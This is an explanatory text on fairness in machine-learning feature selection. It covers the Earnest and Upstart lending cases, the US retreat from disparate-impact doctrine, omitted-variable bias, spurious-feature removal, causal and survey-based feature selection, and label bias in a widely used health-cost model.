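Some features describe the people around an applicant instead of the applicant. Suppose 15% of borrowers from one college default on their loans and 5% of borrowers from another. A lender that uses these rates will predict defaults more accurately across many applicants. But it will penalise every applicant from the first college equally, including the 85% who repay, and none of them can escape the penalty by handling money well. If Black and Hispanic students are more likely to attend colleges with high default rates, they will be more likely to be penalised.

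Earnest, an American student loan company, used a feature of this kind to decide on applications to refinance student loans. The US Department of Education publishes a *cohort default rate* for each college, the average rate at which its former students default. *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the company's settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, describes how Earnest used this rate. Each applicant received a subscore for their college's default rate, which counted towards a total score, and applicants with higher totals got better interest rates. Earnest used the feature until 13 September 2017.

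The model was a scorecard. People chose its features and weights on the hypothesis that these would predict default, so the case is not an example of a network discovering a shortcut in its data. According to the state, Earnest had no firm procedure for checking whether the features predicted default or ability to repay. The state also alleged that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate its refinancing decisions. If so, the judgements behind the first scorecard became the labels or targets for the second model.

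The state alleged that the default rate made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to suffer in approvals and loan terms, and that Earnest never tested its models for such effects. It made several other allegations:

- Until 2018, staff could override the model's recommendations without any written policy on exceptions. They could, for example, offer a discount to an applicant with a job at a top law firm.
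- Until June 2023, Earnest automatically refused applicants who were not citizens and had no green card, before considering whether they could repay.
- Staff who refused an application had to pick the reason from a menu, and some versions of the menu lacked some of the educational features that the models used. Some applicants therefore received a wrong explanation.

Earnest denied the allegations and any violation of the law. It settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court tested the evidence, and the settlement does not give the size of the racial gap. The company agreed to pay $2.5 million, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025).

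Earnest must also test its models and automatic refusal rules for compliance with fair lending law every year and after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must keep an inventory of every model, with its training data and the results of each test. It may not use a college's default rate or rank as an input to any current or future model, and it must drop the green card rule.

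### Disparate impact as a test for features

The case against the default rate did not depend on Earnest wanting to harm anyone. It rested on disparate impact, a doctrine that the US Supreme Court developed in employment cases from 1971 and that the Federal Reserve extended to lending in 1977, when it was in charge of Regulation B. As Relman Colfax explain, the test for a lending model has three steps:

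1. Does the model cause a disproportionate adverse impact on a protected group?
2. Does it serve a legitimate business need?
3. If it does both, is there a less discriminatory alternative that would still serve that need?

Predictive power usually satisfies the second step, since lenders have a legitimate need to know who will repay. A feature chosen by a selection algorithm will almost always pass, because the algorithm selects for predictive power. Applicants' protection therefore comes from the search for an alternative. In Earnest's case, this would have meant asking whether the company could have predicted default about as well without the colleges' default rates.

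Upstart's use of education data led to an unusually open attempt to apply the test. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that Upstart charged graduates of colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students more than similar applicants from other colleges. Upstart disputed this. That December, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to appoint Relman Colfax as an independent monitor with access to the model and its data.

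Before the monitoring began, Upstart had grouped colleges by their students' average admission test scores. It replaced the scores with the average income of each college's graduates. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group, so that these colleges had the same average as the rest. A college whose graduates earn 10% more than the average for such colleges now counts as 10% above the average for all colleges. The adjustment removes the average penalty for attending one of these colleges, but the model's decision about a graduate still depends partly on what other graduates of the same college earn.

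Relman Colfax looked for close proxies, meaning features that predict repayment solely or largely because they correlate with a protected attribute. The firm found no good evidence that any single feature worked this way for race, national origin, sex or age. Several features could identify applicants aged 62 or over, but they did not appear to predict repayment mainly because of their correlation with age. The method could not detect proxies that the model might form by combining features.

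Even so, the model approved Black applicants at a markedly lower rate than white applicants. Relman Colfax measured this with the *adverse impact ratio*, one group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's, and considered the gap large enough to investigate if the ratio was below 0.90. (In the loan example, the rule based on bank statements has a ratio of 0.35.) They stressed that such a gap does not in itself break the law and that they often find one in other lenders' models.

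### How much accuracy may a fairer model lose?

The monitor then searched for a less discriminatory model by retraining Upstart's model on many combinations of its existing features, adjusting the training settings, and measuring accuracy and approval gaps each time. It found an alternative that would probably have been viable and would have reduced the gap for Black applicants. But Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor recommended the search method for future updates instead of the alternative itself. It had not checked whether the alternative would predict risk less accurately for some groups.

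Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, but the two could not agree on how to decide whether an alternative model is accurate enough. Suppose the current model's accuracy is 80%, give or take one percentage point, and the alternative's is 79.5%. Under the monitor's approach, the alternative is acceptable because 79.5% falls within the current model's likely range. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the two models directly. If that difference were half a point, give or take a tenth, the alternative would be less accurate.

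Comparing the models directly is the better way to find out whether there is a difference, but it does not show whether the difference matters. Relman Colfax argues that a loss can be statistically clear and still too small to matter in practice. It notes that some lenders tolerate a drop of up to 5% in a model's performance measure before rebuilding it, and it applies the same limit to less discriminatory alternatives. Upstart replied that it relies on money from lenders and investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy.

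Upstart's model predicts both default and early repayment, because both affect what investors earn. When the monitor considered default alone, a potential alternative was practically indistinguishable from the current model. The business need that counts in the second step of the legal test can therefore affect which alternatives pass the third, and this helps show where the disagreement lies.

The choice of standard can also favor the current model. Developers have already tuned that model to do as well as possible on the chosen accuracy measure, so almost any alternative will score slightly lower. Relman Colfax warns that if an alternative has to match the current model exactly, lenders may rarely or never adopt one, however carefully they search. The firm also concedes that a court might side with Upstart.

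### The change in US credit law

The federal government has since turned against the doctrine that made such searches a legal matter. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). The order made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give enforcement a low priority. It gave agencies that enforce credit law 45 days to review their pending cases. Its central argument is that the threat of liability all but forces businesses to consider race and balance their results by race, which it calls unconstitutional.

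The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now administers Regulation B, then removed the test from it. Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule in force since 21 July 2026, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. Lenders remain liable for intentional discrimination, whether direct or by proxy.

Because the new rule emphasises intention, it would seem not to cover a proxy that was selected automatically, unless someone could show that the lender used it for a discriminatory purpose. A filter that picks the neighbourhood because it predicts repayment has no intention, and the lender may not know that the feature stands in for race.

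The Bureau's main reason is the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics but, in the Bureau's reading, contains no language about effects. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws whose text refers to the effects of an action. The Federal Reserve had relied instead on congressional committee reports, which the Bureau considers too weak a basis. The Bureau also feared that the doctrine might lead lenders to consider protected characteristics when setting policies, and might deter them from trying new or cheaper methods.

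Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Consumer advocates argued that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" when it established the disparate-impact doctrine in 1971. They also noted that under the Act, courts setting punitive damages consider whether a violation was intentional, which implies that some are not. Critics also argued that intent is hard to prove and that disparate-impact claims are especially important where lenders use AI models. They said the Bureau had given no examples of lenders considering protected characteristics to avoid liability.

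The Bureau answered the practical objections by saying that policy cannot override the law, an answer that depends on whether its reading of the Act is right. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. Commenters on both sides pointed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court that has accepted such claims, but supporters of the rule replied that most other appeals courts had only assumed the claims were allowed.

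The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, has asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the rule. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, lists Relman Colfax among the firms representing the plaintiff. The suit challenges the Bureau's reading of the Act and its procedure, including its cost-benefit analysis and the 32 days it allowed for comments.

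Borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages under the federal Fair Housing Act, following a 2015 Supreme Court decision, although the federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on such claims. For car loans, credit cards and most student loans, borrowers now depend largely on state law. The NCLC describes California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as having strong statutes. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal under state law, and in May 2026 Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law.

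Massachusetts announced the Earnest settlement less than three months after the executive order. The state argued that using colleges' default rates violated the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act and therefore also state law. The Bureau's new reading undermines that argument. The state also argued that the practice was unfair under its consumer protection law, an argument that does not depend on the Bureau's reading. A lender could therefore use the feature lawfully under federal credit rules and still face a case in Massachusetts. That may change, because the executive order also directs the US Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact laws or whether those laws are unconstitutional.

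## Does leaving out race, sex and their proxies solve the problem?

Deleting the protected attribute from the data is the most obvious remedy, but the model can use a proxy in its place, as it does in the loan example when the lender deletes group membership but keeps neighbourhood. Deletion can also do harm when every remaining feature is legitimate, because it changes how much weight the model gives each one.

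### How deletion changes the other weights

Suppose an employer set past salaries by the rule

Y = bX + gA,

where Y is pay, X is education, and A is 1 for members of a group that the employer underpaid and 0 for everyone else. Here b is the reward for education and g is the penalty for belonging to the group. An analyst who thinks the penalty unfair leaves out A and fits a regression, which finds the weights with the smallest average squared error, on education alone. The weight on education then comes out as

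b + g × Cov(X, A)/Var(X).

Var(X) is the variance of education, and Cov(X, A) is the covariance of education and group membership. The covariance is negative if the underpaid group has less education. Žliobaitė and Custers (2016), in *Using sensitive personal data may be necessary for avoiding discrimination*, apply this textbook formula to discrimination.

If b = 1, g = −2, Var(X) = 1 and Cov(X, A) = −0.2, the weight on education rises to 1 + (−2) × (−0.2) = 1.4. With half the workers in each group, A has a variance of 0.25, so the underpaid group's average education is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8 lower.

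| | Weight on education | Gap between the groups' average pay |
|---|---|---|
| Education at its true weight, no group penalty | 1 | −0.8 |
| Regression without A | 1.4 | −1.12 |
| Regression with A | 1 | −2.8 |

Workers with little education earned less partly because many of them belonged to the underpaid group. Without A, the regression can only attribute that shortfall to education, so education becomes a partial proxy for group membership. More data would not remove this distortion, which disappears only if the employer never penalised the group or if education is unrelated to membership.

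A short note on the formula, *omitted variable bias* (2015), concludes that removing the protected attribute is likely to amplify discrimination. In this example, this is true only relative to the gap of 0.8 that education accounts for. Compared with the employer's past practice, deleting A cuts the gap by more than half. But the higher weight on education also hurts poorly educated workers outside the underpaid group, whom the old rule did not penalise in this way.

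The note recommends fitting the regression with A included, then replacing the group term with the same constant for everyone. Each unit of education is then worth 1 again, and the gap is 0.8. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, also propose a way to remove proxy effects that keeps more accuracy than banning the contentious features.

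The employer needs to know A to build such a model, but not to apply it to a new worker. Žliobaitė and Custers point out that this need conflicts with the data-protection principle of collecting as little personal data as possible. The EU's AI Act makes an exception that allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

The remedy assumes that the regression has the right form, that the difference in education is an acceptable reason for a difference in pay, and that g measures prejudice. If g instead measures a real difference between the groups in the outcome, replacing it with a constant makes the predictions worse.

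### Deleting the proxies too

A stricter lender could delete every feature that correlates with the protected attribute. In the loan example, this would include the summary of bank statements, which can be used to guess a borrower's group correctly 74% of the time. Deleting it would remove the only evidence in favour of group 0's reliable borrowers.

A strict rule against proxies would remove features from most datasets. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) tries a rule that counts a feature as fair if its correlation with the protected attribute is below 0.10. All the ordinary features passed in only one of the paper's datasets.

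Discarding information can be a way to discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe a bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. If minority and majority applicants default equally often within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated. The bank can still use them to refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas.

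Even deleting a redundant feature can be unsafe, as Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. They study a case where the legitimate features, which they call core features, determine the label exactly. The spurious feature is a combination of core features, so deleting it removes no information.

In their small example, there are three core features. The true label is

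y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃,

and the spurious feature is

s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃.

The training data is a single case with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = z₃ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit this case perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares, as theoretical work suggests gradient descent does.

Without s, the model gives z₁ a weight of 2 and the other features 0, so the squared weights sum to 4. With s, it can give z₁ and s a weight of 1 each, so the squared weights sum to 2. Since s is made up of the core features, this has the same effect as the weights in the last row.

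| | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Model without s | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Model with s, rewritten | 2 | 2 | −2 |

The training case shows nothing about z₂ or z₃. The model with s happens to be right about z₂ and badly wrong about z₃. Deleting s therefore hurts a group whose members differ mainly in z₂ and helps a group whose members differ mainly in z₃. (One passage in the paper has these the wrong way round, but its numbers give this result.)

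Their general condition for linear models compares w, the weight the model gives the spurious feature, with w*, the weight that would predict best for a particular group, counting only the kinds of variation that the training data did not cover. Deleting the feature increases that group's error exactly when w lies between 0 and 2w*. In the example, w is 1, while w* is 1 for the group that varies in z₂ and −1 for the group that varies in z₃.

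A developer cannot check this condition by looking at the spurious feature and the label alone. Khani and Liang prove that, with at least four core features and fewer training cases than features, the same values of the spurious feature and the label are almost always compatible with one test group that deleting the spurious feature helps and another that it hurts. This holds even in a balanced dataset, where the spurious feature and the label are unrelated. Deletion can also hurt a group when different core features determine the label and the spurious feature.

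They then trained a small neural network on 1,000 labelled CelebA photographs to predict whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick. The spurious feature was a separate input recording whether the person wore earrings.

| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with earrings feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
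| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |

Deletion lowered average accuracy by one point, with the losses among people who fit the pattern, but it raised worst-group accuracy by almost 26 points. Anyone who cares most about the people the model misjudges when it relies on a shortcut would call this an improvement.

A filter for toxic comments is a harder case, because the same people can both gain and lose. When Khani and Liang hid 17 identity terms from such a filter, its average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. On comments containing the word "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points for harmless comments but fell by 40 points for toxic ones, so the filter would block fewer harmless comments and let more abuse through.

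Removing one spurious feature can also make a model rely more on another. A model that predicted whether people were wearing lipstick, using both hair colour and earrings, was 37.0% accurate for people wearing only earrings. Without hair colour, its accuracy for this group fell to 33.3%.

These experiments used little labelled data, and in a test with pairs of digits, the accuracy gap between the two models shrank as the training set grew. A Stanford AI Lab post about the work therefore recommends more diverse training data. If accuracy falls because the core features are too noisy, the post suggests collecting better features instead.

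Unlabelled data can help too. Khani and Liang used the model with the earrings feature to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a new model without that feature on both the original and the new labels. The new model was 83.2% accurate overall and 58.7% accurate for people wearing only earrings, so it recovered most of the lost average accuracy and kept the gain for the worst group. In their linear theory, however, a model trained this way makes the same predictions as the one that uses the spurious feature, so an attribute can influence a model's predictions even when it is not among the inputs.

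### Selecting features with a fairness penalty

Instead of deleting features by rule, a developer can weigh what each one adds in accuracy against what it adds in unfairness. Belitz, Jiang and Bosch (2021), in *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning*, do this with a selector that looks for the features with the highest value of

accuracy − weight × unfairness.

They measure accuracy by AUC, and the developer chooses the weight and the measure of unfairness.

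In the loan example, the neighbourhood has an AUC of 0.82 and the bank statements 0.80, so the selector picks the neighbourhood when the weight on unfairness is zero. If unfairness is measured as the gap between the groups' true positive rates, it is 0.80 for the neighbourhood and zero for the statements. Any weight above 0.025 then makes the selector pick the statements.

If unfairness is the gap in approval rates instead, the statements also incur a penalty, because their gap is 0.48 (74% against 26%). If the penalty's weight is above 0.625, using no features scores better than using the statements. The penalty doesn't show which fairness measure is right, and choosing a poor one can remove the evidence that reliable borrowers need.

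Belitz and colleagues tested penalty weights from 0 to 4 on four datasets, one of them simulated, with six unfairness measures and three types of classifier. For most combinations, a higher weight reduced unfairness and made the selector less likely to choose protected attributes and other unfair features. Accuracy fell along with unfairness, by an amount they consider generally proportionate. Where unfairness was low to begin with, the penalty changed neither unfairness nor accuracy.

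### Causal tests for features

Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*, start by having people name the *admissible* features, through which a protected attribute may legitimately affect the decision. In a loan application, these might be the type and length of the loan requested. A method called SeqSel then goes through the remaining features and accepts one if it passes either of these tests:

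1. Once some of the admissible features are known, the feature tells nothing more about the protected attribute.
2. Once the admissible features and those accepted by the first test are known, the feature tells nothing more about the label.

A feature that passes the first test adds no new information about the group. A feature that passes only the second may contain such information, but the best possible predictor would not use it. The guarantee for such a feature therefore fails if the trained model is not the best possible one.

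Running many statistical tests produces false alarms, so GrpSel, a faster version of SeqSel, tests features in batches and splits a batch only if it fails the test. On simulated data with 1,000 records and 1,000 features, SeqSel discarded about 47 harmless features, while GrpSel discarded fewer than five.

Galhotra and colleagues tested SeqSel and GrpSel on public data about medical spending, credit, reoffending and income. Models that used every feature were the most accurate but had the largest gaps in error rates. Models that used only the admissible features were fair but much less accurate. SeqSel and GrpSel kept the gaps small without losing much accuracy. In the COMPAS data, the mutual information between race and the outcome, given the admissible features, was 0.01 for the recorded outcome and zero for the new model's predictions. The corresponding figures for sex in the income data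 were 0.03 and 0.01.

These results depend heavily on which features people declare admissible. In the income data, sex was the protected attribute and the admissible features included occupation and weekly hours, so any effect of sex on income through the choice of job counted as fair. Age was a protected attribute in the credit data but an admissible feature in the COMPAS data. Galhotra and colleagues note that an admissible feature in the COMPAS data correlated with race, and that this affected the trained model's fairness.

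The tests also don't check whether a feature has the right weight. If the analyst in the salary example declares education admissible, a model that uses only education passes, even though education has an inflated weight of 1.4.

### Asking people which features are fair

Someone has to decide which features a model may use, and one option is to ask the public. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) asked 576 Americans whether it was fair to base bail decisions on each of ten kinds of information that COMPAS collects. The table shows the answers of the 196 participants recruited through Amazon's marketplace for online tasks. The rest, a more representative sample, ranked the features similarly but disagreed more among themselves.

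| Information about the defendant | Judged fair to use |
|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% |
| Own criminal history | 94% |
| Substance abuse | 68% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% |
| Personality | 46% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% |
| Safety of neighbourhood | 30% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% |
| Social life and free time | 23% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% |

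None of these features is a protected attribute, yet most participants called half of them unfair. In a pilot survey, people justified their judgements mainly by whether a feature was relevant, could be measured reliably or caused the outcome, and they mentioned discrimination less often.

Participants disagreed most about causes, such as whether a feature leads people to break bail or results from belonging to a protected group. But a single statistical model could predict 88% of the fairness judgements from participants' beliefs about each feature. This suggests participants disagreed more about the facts than about which facts matter morally. If so, better evidence might settle some of the disputes.

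Judgements like these can guide feature selection. In *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues had 200 people rate nine features in the COMPAS data, including race, sex and age. They defined a model's *process fairness* as the share of people who consider all its features fair to use, and trained a model on each of the 512 possible sets of features.

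The number of prior offences was widely accepted and gave the largest early gain in accuracy. The next large gain came from age, which many people thought unfair to use. Models with high process fairness were therefore less accurate. They also had small gaps in error rates between white and non-white defendants, because the features people approved of revealed little about race. Part of this result is mechanical, since a model with no features treats everyone the same and so has no gap. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues warn that the pattern may fail where widely accepted features correlate with race.

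The result also depends on participants' politics. Very conservative participants rated the features as fairer than very liberal participants did, and lowered their ratings less when told that a feature would increase disparities.

### The case for using the attribute openly

All these methods try to limit the influence of the protected attribute, but sometimes a model needs that attribute to be accurate about the group it is supposed to protect. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that women are usually less likely than men with comparable records to later commit a violent crime. Suppose that 30% of men and 15% of women with a certain record reoffend, and that 80% of defendants with that record are men. A model that ignores sex gives everyone with that record a risk of 27%. If judges detain everyone above 20%, they will detain the women, whose actual risk is 15%.

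The group term in the salary example measured the employer's prejudice, so the analyst was right to neutralise it. Here, if the data records reoffending accurately, the group term measures a real difference in behaviour, and neutralising it would make women's scores too high. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that some jurisdictions, such as Wisconsin, use separate tools for women and men for this reason.

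Evidence about existing tools is mixed. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites work finding that COMPAS scores are calibrated by gender, but also a study finding that COMPAS systematically puts too many women in high-risk groups.

*Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar argument about race in college admissions. It argues that a preference for fairness should change how one uses predictions, for example by setting different cutoffs for different groups, but not how one makes them. According to Inside Higher Ed, their simulation used data from a national study of American students that began in 1988. They built algorithms to admit the students most likely to earn high college grades, some with access to race and some without. Including race could improve both the expected grades of admitted students and the representation of disadvantaged groups.

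Including race in the model could help a college choose among Black applicants, even though they all have the same value for it. Omitting a group term changes the weights on everything else, as in the salary example. If grades or test scores get the wrong weights, the model will also rank Black applicants wrongly against each other.

Including race can also make rankings more stable. *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024) trained ranking models on repeated random samples from the same admissions data and measured how much each applicant's rank varied. Removing race made the outcome more arbitrary for most applicants. But the rankings were unstable under every policy, with at most 9% of applicants consistently in the top 20%.

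### The objection to different treatment

A gender-specific tool gives a man and a woman with identical records different scores, and the man can do nothing about the difference. The tool penalises him for the behaviour of other men, much as Earnest penalised applicants for the defaults of other graduates of their colleges.

Corbett-Davies and Goel would reply that people who pose the same risk should receive the same treatment, and that women do not receive this under a score that ignores sex. Such a score also judges individuals by the behaviour of others, because the rate it applies to women comes mostly from men. Accuracy alone cannot settle whether equal treatment means the same decision for people with the same record or for people with the same risk.

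Supporters of group-aware prediction also disagree about how to use the predictions in decisions. Corbett-Davies and Goel generally favour one cutoff for everyone, with exceptions such as when a diverse student body benefits all students. Kleinberg and colleagues allow for separate cutoffs for different groups, which would treat people with the same predicted outcomes differently.

Whether American law permits the use of a protected attribute depends on the attribute and how it is used. Government agencies may classify people by gender if doing so is substantially related to an important objective, under a 1976 Supreme Court test quoted in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025). Classifying by race requires a compelling interest. In 2023 the Court struck down the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina,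 so a college would now face serious legal obstacles to using the model that Kleinberg and colleagues recommend. The ruling also raises the question of which proxies remain lawful. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could gradually set caps on how strongly a feature may stand in for a protected attribute.

The law is less clear about whether it also forbids using race only while building a model, as the remedy for the salary example requires. Such a model would give two applicants with the same file the same decision whatever their race. Some scholars assume that any such use of race discriminates against white people unless it qualifies as lawful affirmative action. Kim questions that assumption in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, arguing that efforts to remove bias from a model do not necessarily need to be defended as affirmative action.

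## What happens when the model is trained to predict the wrong outcome?

A model can use only legitimate features and still treat people unfairly if its label measures the wrong thing. A hospital may want to predict which patients will need the most care, but databases don't record need directly, so developers train the model on a recorded outcome instead. *Label bias* is a systematic difference between the recorded outcome and the intended one. Careless or uneven labelling can cause it, as with the radiology reports in Spanish, but it can also occur when the label is recorded perfectly.

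### Equal scores, unequal illness

Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to choose which patients to enrol. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools. In a statement, US senator Ron Wyden (2024) named its developer as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. Outside researchers can rarely see how a commercial model works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the tool's inputs, its scores, the outcome it was built to predict and the patients' later medical records.

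The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients between 2013 and 2015, all of them insured. The tool used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and detailed costs, but not race. Patients who scored in the top 3% automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital asked the doctors of patients above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them.

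The researchers compared Black and white patients with the same score and found that the Black patients were sicker on average. If the score measured need equally well for both groups, they would have been equally ill. At the cutoff for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

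They then made the same comparison for medical spending in the following year, and the gap almost disappeared. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

### An accurate forecast of the wrong thing

The tool was trained to predict total medical spending. Sicker people generally cost more, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

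The study does not establish why. Even insured patients can struggle to get care if they lack transport or cannot leave work or children, and these problems are more common among the poor. Relations with doctors may matter too. In a trial the researchers cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on patients in one group and $1,600 on patients in another. A perfect forecast of cost would then be $8,000 both for a patient with four conditions in the first group and for a patient with five in the second. If the programme admits everyone at $8,000 or above, patients in the second group must be sicker to get in. Improving the model's accuracy can't fix this, because its forecasts are already perfect.

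### How much would a different label change?

The study's best-known result comes from a simulation in which correcting the bias raised the Black share of patients who automatically qualify from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation repeatedly swapped a white patient above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient below it, until the next pair were equally healthy.

The simulation shows how large the disparity was, but a hospital should not expect a new model to produce the same change. The swaps relied on patients' actual illnesses, which a model has to predict. The simulation also never replaced a healthier Black patient above the cutoff with a sicker white patient below it.

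A second experiment better shows what a hospital could achieve. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way, without using race, but each on a different label: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
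|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting the outcome it was trained on, but none was bad at predicting the others. A developer could have defended any of the three, and total cost was the industry's standard choice. Yet the Black share of the top group nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

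The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and kept the features and training process the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Some improvement was expected, since the new label included health and the test measured health, but changing the label alone removed most of the disparity.

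In a public statement quoted by Healthcare Finance News, Optum called the researchers' conclusions misleading and said the cost model was only one of many pieces of information meant to guide patient selection. Doctors had a say in who enrolled, so the study can partly test this defence. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have given 26.9%. At this hospital, then, the doctors' other information did little to correct the score.

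### Is this a spurious correlation?

Illness causes spending, so the link between illness and cost is not spurious in the statistical sense. But the model can still use features that predict cost through a correlation that is stable but illegitimate for the task. Last year's spending predicts next year's partly because sick people tend to stay sick, which is relevant to the programme. Another reason is that people with easy access to care tend to keep it, which does not justify giving them a nurse.

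Other medical models have the same weakness. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These are irrelevant to preventing strokes, but they are signs that a patient uses a lot of health care.

These cases differ from the loan example in how the mistakes appear in the data. A reliable borrower's repayment record shows that the loan model was wrong to refuse them, but when a cost model gives a low score to a very sick patient who rarely sees a doctor, the patient's low bills make the score look correct. Worst-group accuracy measured against cost would look fine, and the model would keep predicting cost well for new patients as long as access to care stayed unequal. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer,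 2021) therefore treats mismeasured labels as a distinct source of bias that is harder to detect than others.

### Could removing features have fixed it?

Leaving out race did not prevent the bias, and adding it would probably have made the bias worse. A cost model given each patient's race can predict the lower spending on Black patients more accurately, which would lower their scores.

However, removing other features can help. In the invented example, a model given a patient's conditions and last year's spending can calculate how much the health system spends on that patient per condition. Without last year's spending or any other sign of the patient's group, it has to use the average across groups. If the groups are equally large and equally ill, that average is $1,800 per condition, so everyone with five conditions gets a score of $9,000. The model is now worse at predicting cost but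 better at ranking patients by need.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, found this effect in the synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost, one on 150 features, including demographics and past spending, and the other on only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients.

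They also proved, put simply, that dropping a feature is sure to help if, among people who are alike on the other features, it is correlated with the recorded label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Dropping it also helps if it has no correlation with the true outcome. The proof assumes that the model's prediction depends linearly on the feature.

Policing can make a feature predict rearrest and reoffending in opposite directions. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer to get the same number of arrests there. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, they are less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests that uses neighbourhood as an input will wrongly rate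 them as more likely to reoffend. This matters for tools such as COMPAS, which, as *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) points out, predicts rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending.

Checking the condition requires knowing how the feature relates to the true outcome, which usually nobody has recorded. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate offending when they applied the condition to 25,918 felony cases. Whether leaving out the arrest location helped or hurt depended on what they assumed about crime in heavily policed areas.

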